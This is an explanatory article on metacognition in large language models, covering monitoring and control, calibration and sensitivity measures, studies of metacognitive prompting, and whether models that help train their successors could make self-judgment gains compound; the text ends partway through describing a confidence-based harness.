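# Does prompting improve AI metacognition, and could models that train their successors make the gains compound?

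## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to test it

Metacognition is monitoring one's own reasoning and outputs and changing course in response. The term comes from psychology, but since about 2023 researchers have also applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, or tell it to check its work before answering, and some such instructions make the model's judgments of its own output more accurate. Models also write and grade some of the material developers use to train later models. This suggests a loop in which better self-judgment produces better training material, which produces a model that judges itself better still. Whether this loop occurs, and whether it speeds up or fades, depends on several claims that each need separate evidence.

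### Monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s, though experiments on the subject are older. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Josef Hart showed in 1965 that people who cannot recall an answer often have a reliable feeling of whether they know it.

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) set out a framework for human memory that AI papers still cite. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds an up-to-date model of the task's progress. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues, changes or stops the work. Control brings back no information by itself, so a system that regulates its own work also needs monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control, when a system can observe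 its work but not change it.

A student learning vocabulary monitors her learning when she judges whether she knows a word, and controls it when she uses that judgment to decide whether to study the word longer or move on. Her control can be sensible even when her monitoring is inaccurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, researchers told college students to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on a later test, but the students recalled only 49% of the items.

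A language model asked for the date of an obscure treaty might produce a date with 55% confidence and, because that confidence is low, run a web search before replying. Estimating its confidence is monitoring, and searching because of that estimate is control. If the model instead presented the date as settled fact despite its 55% confidence, it would have monitored without controlling anything. A model that searched on every question, whatever its confidence, might do well, but its self-judgment would not have contributed to the result.

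Two cautions from research on people also apply to models. First, Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds the way an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an instrument whose accuracy and distortions both need study. A model's statement that it is sure should likewise be treated as data and compared with whether its answer was right. Second, they noted that people's judgments of how hard something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall do not correlate highly. Self-judgment may therefore be several skills, and a prompt that makes a model's stated confidence more accurate might not help it find the faulty line in a proof.

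### A looser use of the word

AI researchers have not settled on one meaning of metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that many papers call a method metacognitive when it only has a model reflect on an answer and revise it, which often fits the psychological sense only loosely. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) found the label applied to work as different as retrieval planning, confidence estimation, tool use and memory for software agents. They want the word to refer to a function, without implying that the system is conscious, and they count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available to guide what happens next.

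In their scheme, a model produces some intermediate material *u*, such as a draft or a set of candidate answers. An assessment turns *u* into a signal *z* about the state of the work, and a policy maps *z* to an action *a*: revise, search, stop, or decline to answer. In stronger cases, the outcome also changes the system's later state. A "reflect and revise" prompt reliably produces a second draft, but that draft may not depend on any informative *z*, in which case the model is only resampling or rewriting. A rise in accuracy after such a prompt therefore does not show better self-judgment, because the second attempt or the extra text to work with could account for it.

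### How a model runs and how training changes it

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They normally stay fixed once training ends. The prompt is the text the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. While processing a prompt, the model computes activations, which are intermediate numbers specific to that input. Researchers can read these activations, and in some experiments they add a pattern to them to see whether the model reports it. A prompt changes the activations but not the weights, so any improvement it produces lasts only while the prompt is present.

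A language model produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore give different answers, and it is often useful to sample several. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, five independent answers will include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Picking one of the five at random would still give a correct answer only 40% of the time, while a judge that always recognized a correct answer would raise that to about 92%. Most of the practical interest in self-judgment is in how much of this improvement a model can achieve by judging its own answers.

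Agreement among the samples is one easy way to judge them, since an answer that appears in four samples out of five is often more likely to be correct than one that appears once. But agreement measures what the model tends to produce, and a model can repeat the same mistake. People may have a similar weakness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes evidence that human confidence tracks how consistently a person would reach the same decision, and that quick, confident answers predict what most other people will choose, whether or not it is correct.

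Training is what changes the weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment across a very large body of text. Afterwards they refine it, mainly by two methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example responses, and the training program adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable.
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is called the reward.

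A model's self-judgment can determine which of its outputs become examples for fine-tuning, and it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The verifier is whatever decides whether an output is good. It can be the model itself, another model, a software test or a person.

An earlier model can affect a later one in three main ways. Its text can go into the later model's training set, it can rate or filter text from elsewhere, or it can help with the research, for instance by writing training code. A successor is a later model whose training used any of these. Developers may start it from the earlier model's weights or train it from scratch, in which case the earlier model affects it only through the data, the judgments and the research.

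### Four claims

With this vocabulary the loop comes apart into four claims:

1. Prompts improve a model's self-judgment.
2. Better self-judgment gives better training signals.
3. A successor trained on those signals judges itself better.
4. The gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.

Each step in this list can fail even when the one before it holds, so a good result with a prompt is not a sign that models are about to improve without limit.

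Testing whether prompts help takes the fewest resources of the four tests. An experimenter gives one model a set of questions with known answers, with and without the prompt, and compares how well its judgments of its own performance match its successes and failures. The number of right answers is measured separately. The prompt should also beat an alternative that uses the same amount of computation, such as an equally long instruction that doesn't mention self-checking, because otherwise the benefit may come from the extra text.

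Training on a model's judgments of its own outputs requires those judgments to rank the outputs correctly, and a prompt can make the model's average confidence more accurate without improving the ranking at all. Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right. A prompt that lowers every figure to 60% makes its stated confidence match its success rate, which helps a user decide how far to trust the model. But the new figures are useless for training, because every answer still has the same score and nothing separates the good ones from the bad.

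A direct test would train two copies of one model with equal amounts of data and computation. One copy would train on outputs it selected with its ordinary judgment, and the other on outputs it selected with the help of the prompt. The experimenter would then test both on new problems, using a verifier from outside the loop, such as an answer key. If the copy that used the prompt did better, the improved judgments helped training. The verifier has to come from outside because a model that grades its own progress with the same judgment that chose its training data can miss the same errors at both stages and still report success.

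Even if the signals are better and the successor solves more problems, it may be no better at judging itself. It no longer makes the easy mistakes, and those that remain may be the ones that look right. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made it harder for them to assess their own answers accurately. The study covered only digit-manipulation tasks, but it shows that self-judgment does not automatically improve with ability.

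A test of the third claim therefore has to measure the successor's self-judgment separately from its accuracy, on questions absent from its training. The successor has to beat its predecessor with the prompt. If the successor without a prompt only matches the prompted predecessor, training has stored the prompt's effect in the weights, which removes the need for the prompt but adds no improvement beyond it. The successor should also beat a successor trained on outputs that the experimenter picked at random, because extra training of almost any kind can shift how a model states its confidence.

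The gain ratio is useful for testing the last claim. It is the improvement in one generation divided by the improvement in the generation before. If a score goes from *m*₀ to *m*₁ to *m*₂, the ratio is (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀). Suppose the first generation gains 10 points and the ratio then stays constant at *r*. If 0 ≤ *r* < 1, the total gain can never exceed 10 / (1 − *r*) points, however many generations follow.

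| Gain ratio | First four gains, in points | Total if the process never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | no limit, and accelerating |

If the ratio stays at, say, 0.5, faster generations only make the total gain approach the same ceiling sooner. "Recursive self-improvement" means improvement that also raises a system's capacity to make further improvements. Every row of the table is compatible with that definition, including the one that tops out at 20 points.

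Measuring a single gain ratio requires three models, the original and two successors, and measuring a trend requires more. A test marked out of 100 can't show a ratio of 1 or more indefinitely, so experimenters need harder problems as the models improve, or a measure without a ceiling. They also have to keep the other inputs the same. If each generation also receives more computing power, fresh human data and a better training method, the gains may not shrink, but experimenters can't attribute that to the loop.

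### Three loops

People use "the model improves itself" for at least three processes, which differ in what changes and in who checks the result.

The quickest loop is revision within one conversation. The model answers, criticizes its answer and writes another, perhaps several times in a minute. Its weights don't change, so any gain lasts only as long as the text does, though some systems save notes and add them to later prompts. Evidence from this loop helps show whether prompts work, but it has very little bearing on successor models.

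Self-training updates a model's weights using the model's outputs and its own judgments of them. This is the most direct setting for testing the second, third and fourth claims, because experimenters can run several rounds while holding nearly everything else constant. Shared blind spots also do the most damage here, because the same model produces and judges the outputs. If it judges an error to be correct, that error goes into the training data as a good example.

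The slowest and widest loop is the use of AI at a laboratory to help build the next model. AI systems write code, prepare data, grade outputs and help to run experiments, while people decide much of what to attempt and what to keep. Self-judgment is only one of many factors in this loop, because running code or an experiment gives a result that doesn't depend on how confident the model was. A laboratory could speed up a great deal with models that judge themselves poorly, so reports of faster research do not show that the self-judgment chain works. Nor can we conclude that progress at laboratories will stop because self-training fails in a small experiment. Liu and colleagues report the view that current self-improving agents are rigid because they rely on fixed monitoring procedures that people designed in advance. They regard how to divide monitoring between people and machines as an open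 question.

The laboratory loop goes back to an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He concluded that it could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage in the essay *Technological Singularity*.

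Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human designer, so it doesn't establish how far a loop can get with weaker systems and people still doing part of the work. It also doesn't establish the gain ratio, which is the size of each improvement relative to the previous one. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, Good's premise that machines can design better machines still holds, but the total improvement levels off.

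## Measuring whether a model judges its own outputs well

To test how well a model judges its own answers, an evaluator needs to know whether each answer was right and how confident the model was in it. The model can state its confidence as a number, or the evaluator can compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Several measures turn these pairs of correctness and confidence into a score, and they can rank the same models differently.

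### Calibration, ranking and thresholds

Evaluators usually start with expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. A model can score perfectly on this measure without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, as Cacioli (2026) shows in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* with two imaginary models. Model A attaches 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right, so its calibration error is zero. Model B gets 80% right, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones. Its calibration error is 16 points, even though a user could tell from its confidence exactly which answers to trust.

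The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and Model B scores 0.074 against 0.090 because the score improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But the score also improves with accuracy. A model that attaches its overall success rate to every answer scores 0.09 if it gets 90% right and 0.24 if it gets 60% right, though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in either case.

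AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. An evaluator who cares about calibration therefore has to report calibration as well.

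Some models and prompts give only a yes or a no, and for these an evaluator can use type-2 d′. ("Type 1" refers to the task itself and "type 2" to judgments about one's performance on it.) The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right answers that the model marks as sure, F is the share of wrong answers that it marks as sure, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, treat 0 as chance, about 0.5 as low, about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

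Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It says "sure" on 60 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The experimenter then adds a prompt that urges caution, and the model says "sure" on 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

| | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" on right answers (H) | 60 of 70 | 45 of 70 |
| "Sure" on wrong answers (F) | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
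| Share of "sure" answers that are right | 83% | 90% |
| z(H) − z(F) | 1.068 − (−0.253) | 0.366 − (−0.967) |
| Type-2 d′ | 1.32 | 1.33 |

The cautious prompt raises the model's threshold for saying "sure", but the model tells right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Answers it marks "sure" are now right 90% of the time, so a user who needs to avoid errors may well prefer this prompt. However, the model has also stopped saying "sure" on 15 answers that were right.

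A single d′ can mislead when the sample is small or when the formula's assumption about confidence is wrong. With only 100 questions, each figure in the example has a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to reliably detect a modest improvement. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.03. The formula also assumes that confidence varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. Cacioli tested this assumption with word probabilities from four small open models and found that it often fails. With the most unequal spread he found, moving the threshold as the cautious prompt does would by itself raise d′ by about 0.16. AUROC avoids this problem because it covers every threshold, but it requires graded confidence.

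### Why accurate models look more self-aware

A larger defect of both AUROC and type-2 d′ is that they tend to rise when a model gets better at the task. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Signal detection theory represents the evidence as a position on a line. Positive sentences form one bell curve on the line and negative sentences another, and the distance between the curves is the type-1 d′. The model's answer depends on which side of a cut-off the evidence falls, and its confidence increases with distance from the cut-off. If the curves are far apart, most right answers lie far from the cut-off and the few errors lie close to it. Confidence then easily separates right answers from errors, even though the model is no better at using its evidence.

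Accuracy has a large effect on AUROC. In the standard version of the theory, an unbiased judge that uses all its evidence has an AUROC of about 0.66 if it gets 69% of the questions right, and about 0.80 if it gets 84% right. Ranking these two judges by AUROC would put the more accurate one well ahead, even though both judge themselves as well as their evidence allows.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the type-1 d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives the share of the available evidence that the confidence ratings reflect. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all of it, and a ratio of 0.5 means they are only as good as those of an ideal judge with half the model's d′.

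Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged the sentiment of 20,000 sentences, whether each of 10,000 others came from speech or writing, and whether each of another 10,000 was missing a "the", rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. AUROC followed type-1 d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed between tasks while the ratio did not, so most of the apparent change in self-judgment came from task difficulty. Mistral on the speech task had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the sentiment task. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has questioned whether even the ratio is fully independent of accuracy.

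They also ran an experiment similar to the cautious prompt, telling the models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk and measuring how far the threshold between the answers moved. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most comparisons. The models' ability to tell the sentences apart changed clearly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, though one of those changes, for GPT-5, was 41%. This threshold applied to answers rather than confidence, but the result shows how readily an ordinary instruction can move a threshold.

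The ratio only works for tasks with two possible answers, which excludes open questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Cacioli used it on open questions in an early version of his paper but later withdrew the measure, because forcing the data into a two-answer form keeps the ratio near 1 whatever the model does. He now measures the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. In the worked example, that share is about 17% under both prompts.

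His paper also shows how much the results depend on how answers are scored. It covers four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and 224,000 answers to factual questions. Earlier versions reported that ranking the models by accuracy exactly reversed their ranking by how informative their confidence was. But the automatic scorer had rejected many right answers that came inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this weakened the pattern on one set of questions and eliminated it on the other. The models still differed, with confidence removing 30% of the uncertainty for the basic version of Llama 3 and 15% for Gemma 2. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Anyone choosing a model to filter training data would need to know both that Llama gained more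 and that Gemma's selected answers were still more often right.

### Tests that do not take the model's word for it

A model can learn from human writing which questions sound hard and lower its confidence on them, without any access to what it knows. It can also be biased toward an answer it has just given. Park and colleagues address the second problem by asking the model a trivia question in one conversation and asking whether it knows the answer in another, so that it never sees its own answer when it judges its knowledge. The judgment is still a self-report, but they score it against what the model did in the other conversation.

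| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Claim matches result | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 36.2% | 61.7% | 0.64 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 53.7% | 14.6% | 49.6% | 0.20 |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.5% | 19.1% | 52.8% | 0.04 |

Gemini's claims about what it knows match its results most often, yet its d′ is the lowest of the three commercial models. Its agreement would have been higher, at 92.7%, if it had claimed to know every answer. Claude's agreement is lower because it is cautious, and it correctly answered 82% of the questions it claimed not to know. Small open models score poorly, but type-2 d′ does not correct for accuracy, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.20 may not be entirely due to self-judgment. Park and colleagues also use the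 two questions to train models.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids self-report by adapting experiments in which animals can decline a trial when they are unsure. In his Delegate Game, the model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the number of questions the team gets right. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman also tests the model beforehand on all the questions, without the option to delegate, to find out which ones it tends to get right. A model that monitors its own knowledge should answer those and delegate the rest.

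He tested 17 models on 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 short factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form. Models could guess from a question's surface features whether they would get it right, so he controlled for topic, question length and, for the science questions, human-rated difficulty. After these controls, the correlation between knowing an answer and choosing to give it was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models generally did better. The best correlation between the decisions and the model's uncertainty in the plain test, measured by its word probabilities, was nearly 0.5. This suggests that the models did poorly partly because their confidence is a poor guide to correctness and partly because they fail to act on it.

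Surface cues often influenced the decisions as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and they sometimes misled the model. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what either it or the teammate scored alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

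Because the game scores decisions, a model can monitor itself reasonably well and still do badly. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models had a strong bias toward answering. An interim report on the same game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that 8 of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating on the science questions, but only 2 did on the factual ones. Much of the difference came from the models' thresholds for delegating. GPT-4o answered too many factual questions itself, and two older Claude models delegated too many. These are failures of control, and a prompt that corrected them could improve the results without improving monitoring.

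### What the evidence shows so far

In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that models' sensitivity is generally weak to moderate. The calibration studies they cite had mixed results. Cash and colleagues found models overconfident across several tasks, while Pavlovic and colleagues found them underconfident on an exam about coaching. Overconfidence is more common, especially in small models and in large models on hard tasks. Some commercial models have separated their right and wrong judgments better than people do, for instance when predicting American football results, but those experiments often used fewer than 50 examples.

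Experience seems to do little to improve how well models judge their own performance. Cash and colleagues found that models, unlike the people in their study, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predict their own success better than chance, but that their predictions do not improve as they become familiar with a task. Models built to reason at length predicted no better than the others. These results are discouraging for a loop that depends on self-judgment improving, though they concern learning within a conversation, not training.

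Sha and colleagues' digit-manipulation study, which found that long reasoning raised accuracy but hurt self-assessment, also found that training small models on the written reasoning of large ones reduced the small models' sensitivity. In some families of reasoning models, the smallest was the best at judging its own outputs. Because the study used only one kind of task, it shows that these effects can happen but is weak evidence of how often they do. Other studies in the survey find that larger models judge themselves better, but they tested few models, and few of those were mid-sized.

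Servajean and Servajean report the most favourable results. Their ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the models' ratings used most of the available evidence. The large number of trials makes this hard to dismiss as noise. These results are compatible with the weak ones elsewhere because the ratio controls for how much evidence the model had, and because choosing between two labels for a sentence is much simpler than predicting whether one can answer a science question. Models may use their evidence fairly well in simple tasks but still have little evidence to use in hard ones. None of the ratios reached 1, so a prompt could still help somewhat even in simple tasks.

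How an experimenter asks for confidence can also change the result. In *Rescaling confidence*, Dai (2026) applied meta-d′ to ratings on different scales. Liu and colleagues reported that over 75% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values, and that a 0–20 scale gave more informative ratings. A prompt that changes the scale could therefore improve the measured self-judgment by giving the model a better way to express it.

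### Controls for a study of prompts

Showing that a prompt improves self-judgment requires ruling out the simpler explanations above. Five controls cover most of them.

- Compare the prompt with a filler prompt of equal length. Any change of wording can change what a model does. In Ackerman's game, nearly 30% of the answers that models chose to give differed from their answers in the plain test, though nothing in the game called for a change. In another of his experiments, which told models that their earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, he used a control prompt that said the answer had been "lost in transmission" and counted only the changes beyond that baseline.
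- Report accuracy and sensitivity separately, along with how often the model says it is sure. The cleanest design collects one set of answers and then asks for judgments of those same answers under each prompt, so that accuracy cannot move. If the prompt has to be present while the model answers, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ can correct for accuracy on two-choice tasks.
- Choose the wording on one set of tasks and test it on others, including other subjects. In Cacioli's data, Gemma 2's confidence removed 28% of the uncertainty on questions about popular culture and 8% on science and technology, so a result from one subject may not hold in the next.
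- Have people check a sample of the scoring under both prompts. Instructions to reflect may make answers longer, and Cacioli's scorer went wrong on long answers.
- Use enough questions to detect the expected effect, and give the margin of error. A hundred questions can reveal a large change in accuracy, but the number of wrong answers among them is usually too small for a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

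## Prompting a model to plan, monitor and state its confidence

Some prompts that researchers call metacognitive give the model steps to follow while it answers. Others change how it expresses uncertainty, or ask for a confidence score that a separate program can use. Studies of these prompts measure different things, and much of the evidence is about task accuracy rather than how well the model judges its own performance.

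### Five steps in one prompt

An early design, which later researchers use as a baseline, comes from Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, a paper they presented at a conference in 2024. A single message asks the model to:

1. clarify its understanding of the text
2. make a preliminary judgment
3. assess that judgment critically, and reassess it if unsure
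4. confirm a final answer and explain it
5. state its confidence from 0 to 100% and explain the figure.

In the paper's example, the model has to classify whether "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" are paraphrases. Its response points out that one question asks about several beaches and the other about one, treats this difference as minor, answers that they are paraphrases and reports 95% confidence. The model reports its confidence after the final decision, so the figure can't affect the answer. Any control has to happen at the third step.

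Wang and Zhao tested the prompt on Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 600 examples from each of ten language datasets. The tasks included spotting paraphrases, drawing inferences from clinical notes and labelling legal documents. The simplest baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, which adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Averaged over the datasets, the five-step prompt scored 4.8% to 6.4% higher than this baseline in relative terms, depending on the model.

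The gains were largest on specialist text. GPT-4's score for labelling European Union laws rose from 37.4 to 43.8 out of 100, while its accuracy on paraphrases rose from 88.9% to 89.9%. With 600 examples, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and Zhao also reported the best result from several runs, which tends to inflate small gains.

The extra text the prompt makes the model write probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a version with five worked examples also beat a majority vote over ten chain-of-thought answers, by 2.2% to 3.5%. However, these are all gains in task scores. Wang and Zhao examined how stated confidence related to performance under their prompt, but they would need to compare that relationship across prompts to show that theirs improved self-judgment.

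### Planning, monitoring and evaluation

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) object in *Think²* that Wang and Zhao's tasks mostly test recall and basic comprehension, which leave a model little to regulate. They based their own prompt on the psychologist Ann Brown's description of skilled problem solving as a cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluation.

Given a math problem, the model first classifies it and separates the formulas it knows from what it has to derive. It then outlines a strategy and predicts the form of the answer, for instance a positive number below 100. While carrying out the plan, it runs an extra check if a step seems complex. Finally, it compares the result with its prediction, which is a useful check because the model wrote it before doing the calculation.

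Elenjical and colleagues tested the prompt on two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, with about 8 billion weights each. Llama 3 was trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3 was also trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers also tested Wang and Zhao's prompt, adapted to each task. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Plain prompt | Step by step | Wang and Zhao's prompt | Planning cycle |
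|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, school math | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3, predicting a program's output | 5.3 | 25.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3, writing programs | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3, resisting common myths | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, reviewing an earlier answer | 52.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3, school math | 91.7 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3, predicting a program's output | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
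| Qwen3, writing programs | 74.9 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3, resisting common myths | 49.9 | 50.1 | 53.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3, reviewing an earlier answer | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The planning cycle lowered Llama's score on school math by 11 points. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that a small model without training in long reasoning loses track of the calculation while trying to follow the required format. Qwen already writes out its reasoning, so the phases only organize it. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than their reasoning training. Qwen's reasoning mode can be switched off, and running the same tests without it would give a cleaner comparison.

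The benefit to Qwen is also modest. The cycle beat the plain prompt by 4.5 points on writing programs and 3.5 on reviewing earlier answers, but the step-by-step prompt did much better than the cycle on the programs and almost as well on the reviews. On competition math problems, the cycle raised Qwen's score from 4.8% to 5.9%. Elenjical and colleagues limited every output to 2,048 tokens, which probably cut off much of the reasoning on these long problems, so the gain may partly reflect which prompt let Qwen finish within the limit.

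Wang and Zhao's prompt did worse than the plain prompt on school math with both models, so its gains on language tasks evidently don't carry over to every kind of problem.

Elenjical and colleagues' evidence of better self-monitoring comes from volunteers who compared pairs of Qwen's reasoning traces without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Excluding ties, the volunteers judged the planning cycle's trace more self-aware 84% of the time. This is weak evidence, because a model asked for a "monitoring phase" produces text that looks like monitoring whether or not it is tracking its errors. The study did not measure calibration or sensitivity.

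The volunteers' assessments of errors are more informative. Qwen made 24 errors with the planning cycle and improved its answer after 12 of them, compared with 7 of 43 under the other prompts combined. Elenjical and colleagues describe this as a threefold increase in successful self-correction. Much of the difference comes from the plain prompt, with which Qwen improved its answer after only 1 of 20 errors. With the step-by-step prompt it did so after 3 of 12, and with so few cases, its difference from the planning cycle could be due to chance.

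Even models trained to reason do not always benefit from reflection. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition cites work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors through flawed reflection.

Running the full cycle on every question is slow, so Elenjical and colleagues also had the model decide beforehand whether a question needed it. With this step, Llama's accuracy at reviewing earlier answers fell from 68.1% to 57.3%. Qwen gained 2 points on predicting program output but lost 3.5 on writing programs. The researchers suspect that Llama judged difficulty from surface features and skipped the full cycle on short but tricky questions. Ackerman found a similar reliance on surface cues in a delegation game.

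### Matching the wording to the doubt

Models often state false claims in the same confident tone as true ones. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, an earlier paper by the survey's lead author, tried to make a model's wording reflect how unsure it is. They sample 20 further answers to the same question and take the share that support a claim as the model's internal confidence in it. Another model then rates how decisively the original answer worded the claim, from 0 to 1. The claim's score is

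1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If 12 of the 20 samples support a claim and its wording is rated 0.8 for confidence, the score is 1 − |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.8. The overall score is an average that weights each level of confidence equally.

This faithfulness score measures whether a model's wording matches the consistency of its own answers, regardless of whether they are correct. A model that repeats the same mistake in every sample gets a perfect score if it states the mistake without hedging. A higher score is therefore not a gain in accuracy, calibration or sensitivity. One established prompt for improving calibration lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on one set of factual questions from 0.57 to 0.21.

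Without special instructions, the 16 models in the study averaged about 0.5 or less, since they wrote decisively even when their sampled answers disagreed. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages by up to 0.2, and no single wording worked best across models. Twelve strategies that were more elaborate, including personas and promised rewards, gave small gains that varied by model.

The MetaFaith method puts its instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Another model writes these instructions using one of three strategies:

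- asking the model to reflect on its thinking before it answers
- describing it as a system with high metacognitive sensitivity
- combining that description with examples of hedging language.

The combination worked best. Across ten datasets, it raised models' average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a simple request to express uncertainty, while accuracy stayed about the same. Twenty differently worded versions gave nearly identical results. Human judges preferred its answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

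The description of metacognition accounts for only part of this gain. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the hedging examples, GPT-4o mini scored about 0.69 on the factual questions in this test, compared with 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with both the description and the examples. Across the four models they tested this way, the hedging examples alone produced between half and three-quarters of the full improvement. The description alone did slightly better than the examples alone.

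The scoring formula also leaves room for a less interesting explanation. If a model words every claim with the same decisiveness *d*, its score averaged evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1 is

1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2.

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, roughly what the models scored without instructions. A model that always sounds half-certain scores 0.75, which matches the best result in the comparison of strategies, even though its wording doesn't indicate which claims to doubt. The score therefore can't rule out that the prompted models hedged everything equally. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help to settle this. Liu and colleagues computed one for the simpler prompts and found it weak for most models.

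### Good monitoring without control

A model may have useful information about its chances of success and still fail to use it. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models for a confidence score from 0 to 1 before and after each of 100 problems. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

For all nine models, confidence after answering separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.6. Calibration was much worse. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.74 but a calibration error of 53 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every ranking and calibration test. The AUROC figures are rough because accuracy varied from 4% to 58%, and the weakest model had only about four right answers to rank.

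If the models had used these signals, they would have reasoned longer when their confidence was low, but they did not do so consistently. Anthropic's Claude models often reasoned less when they were confident, but several open models reasoned more when confident.

Cao and colleagues therefore moved the control into a separate program, which they call a harness. It works as follows:

1. Before solving the problem, the model gives a gut-feeling score and a short reason, without doing any calculation.
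2. The model solves the problem and, in the same reply, gives its confidence in the answer and a reason.
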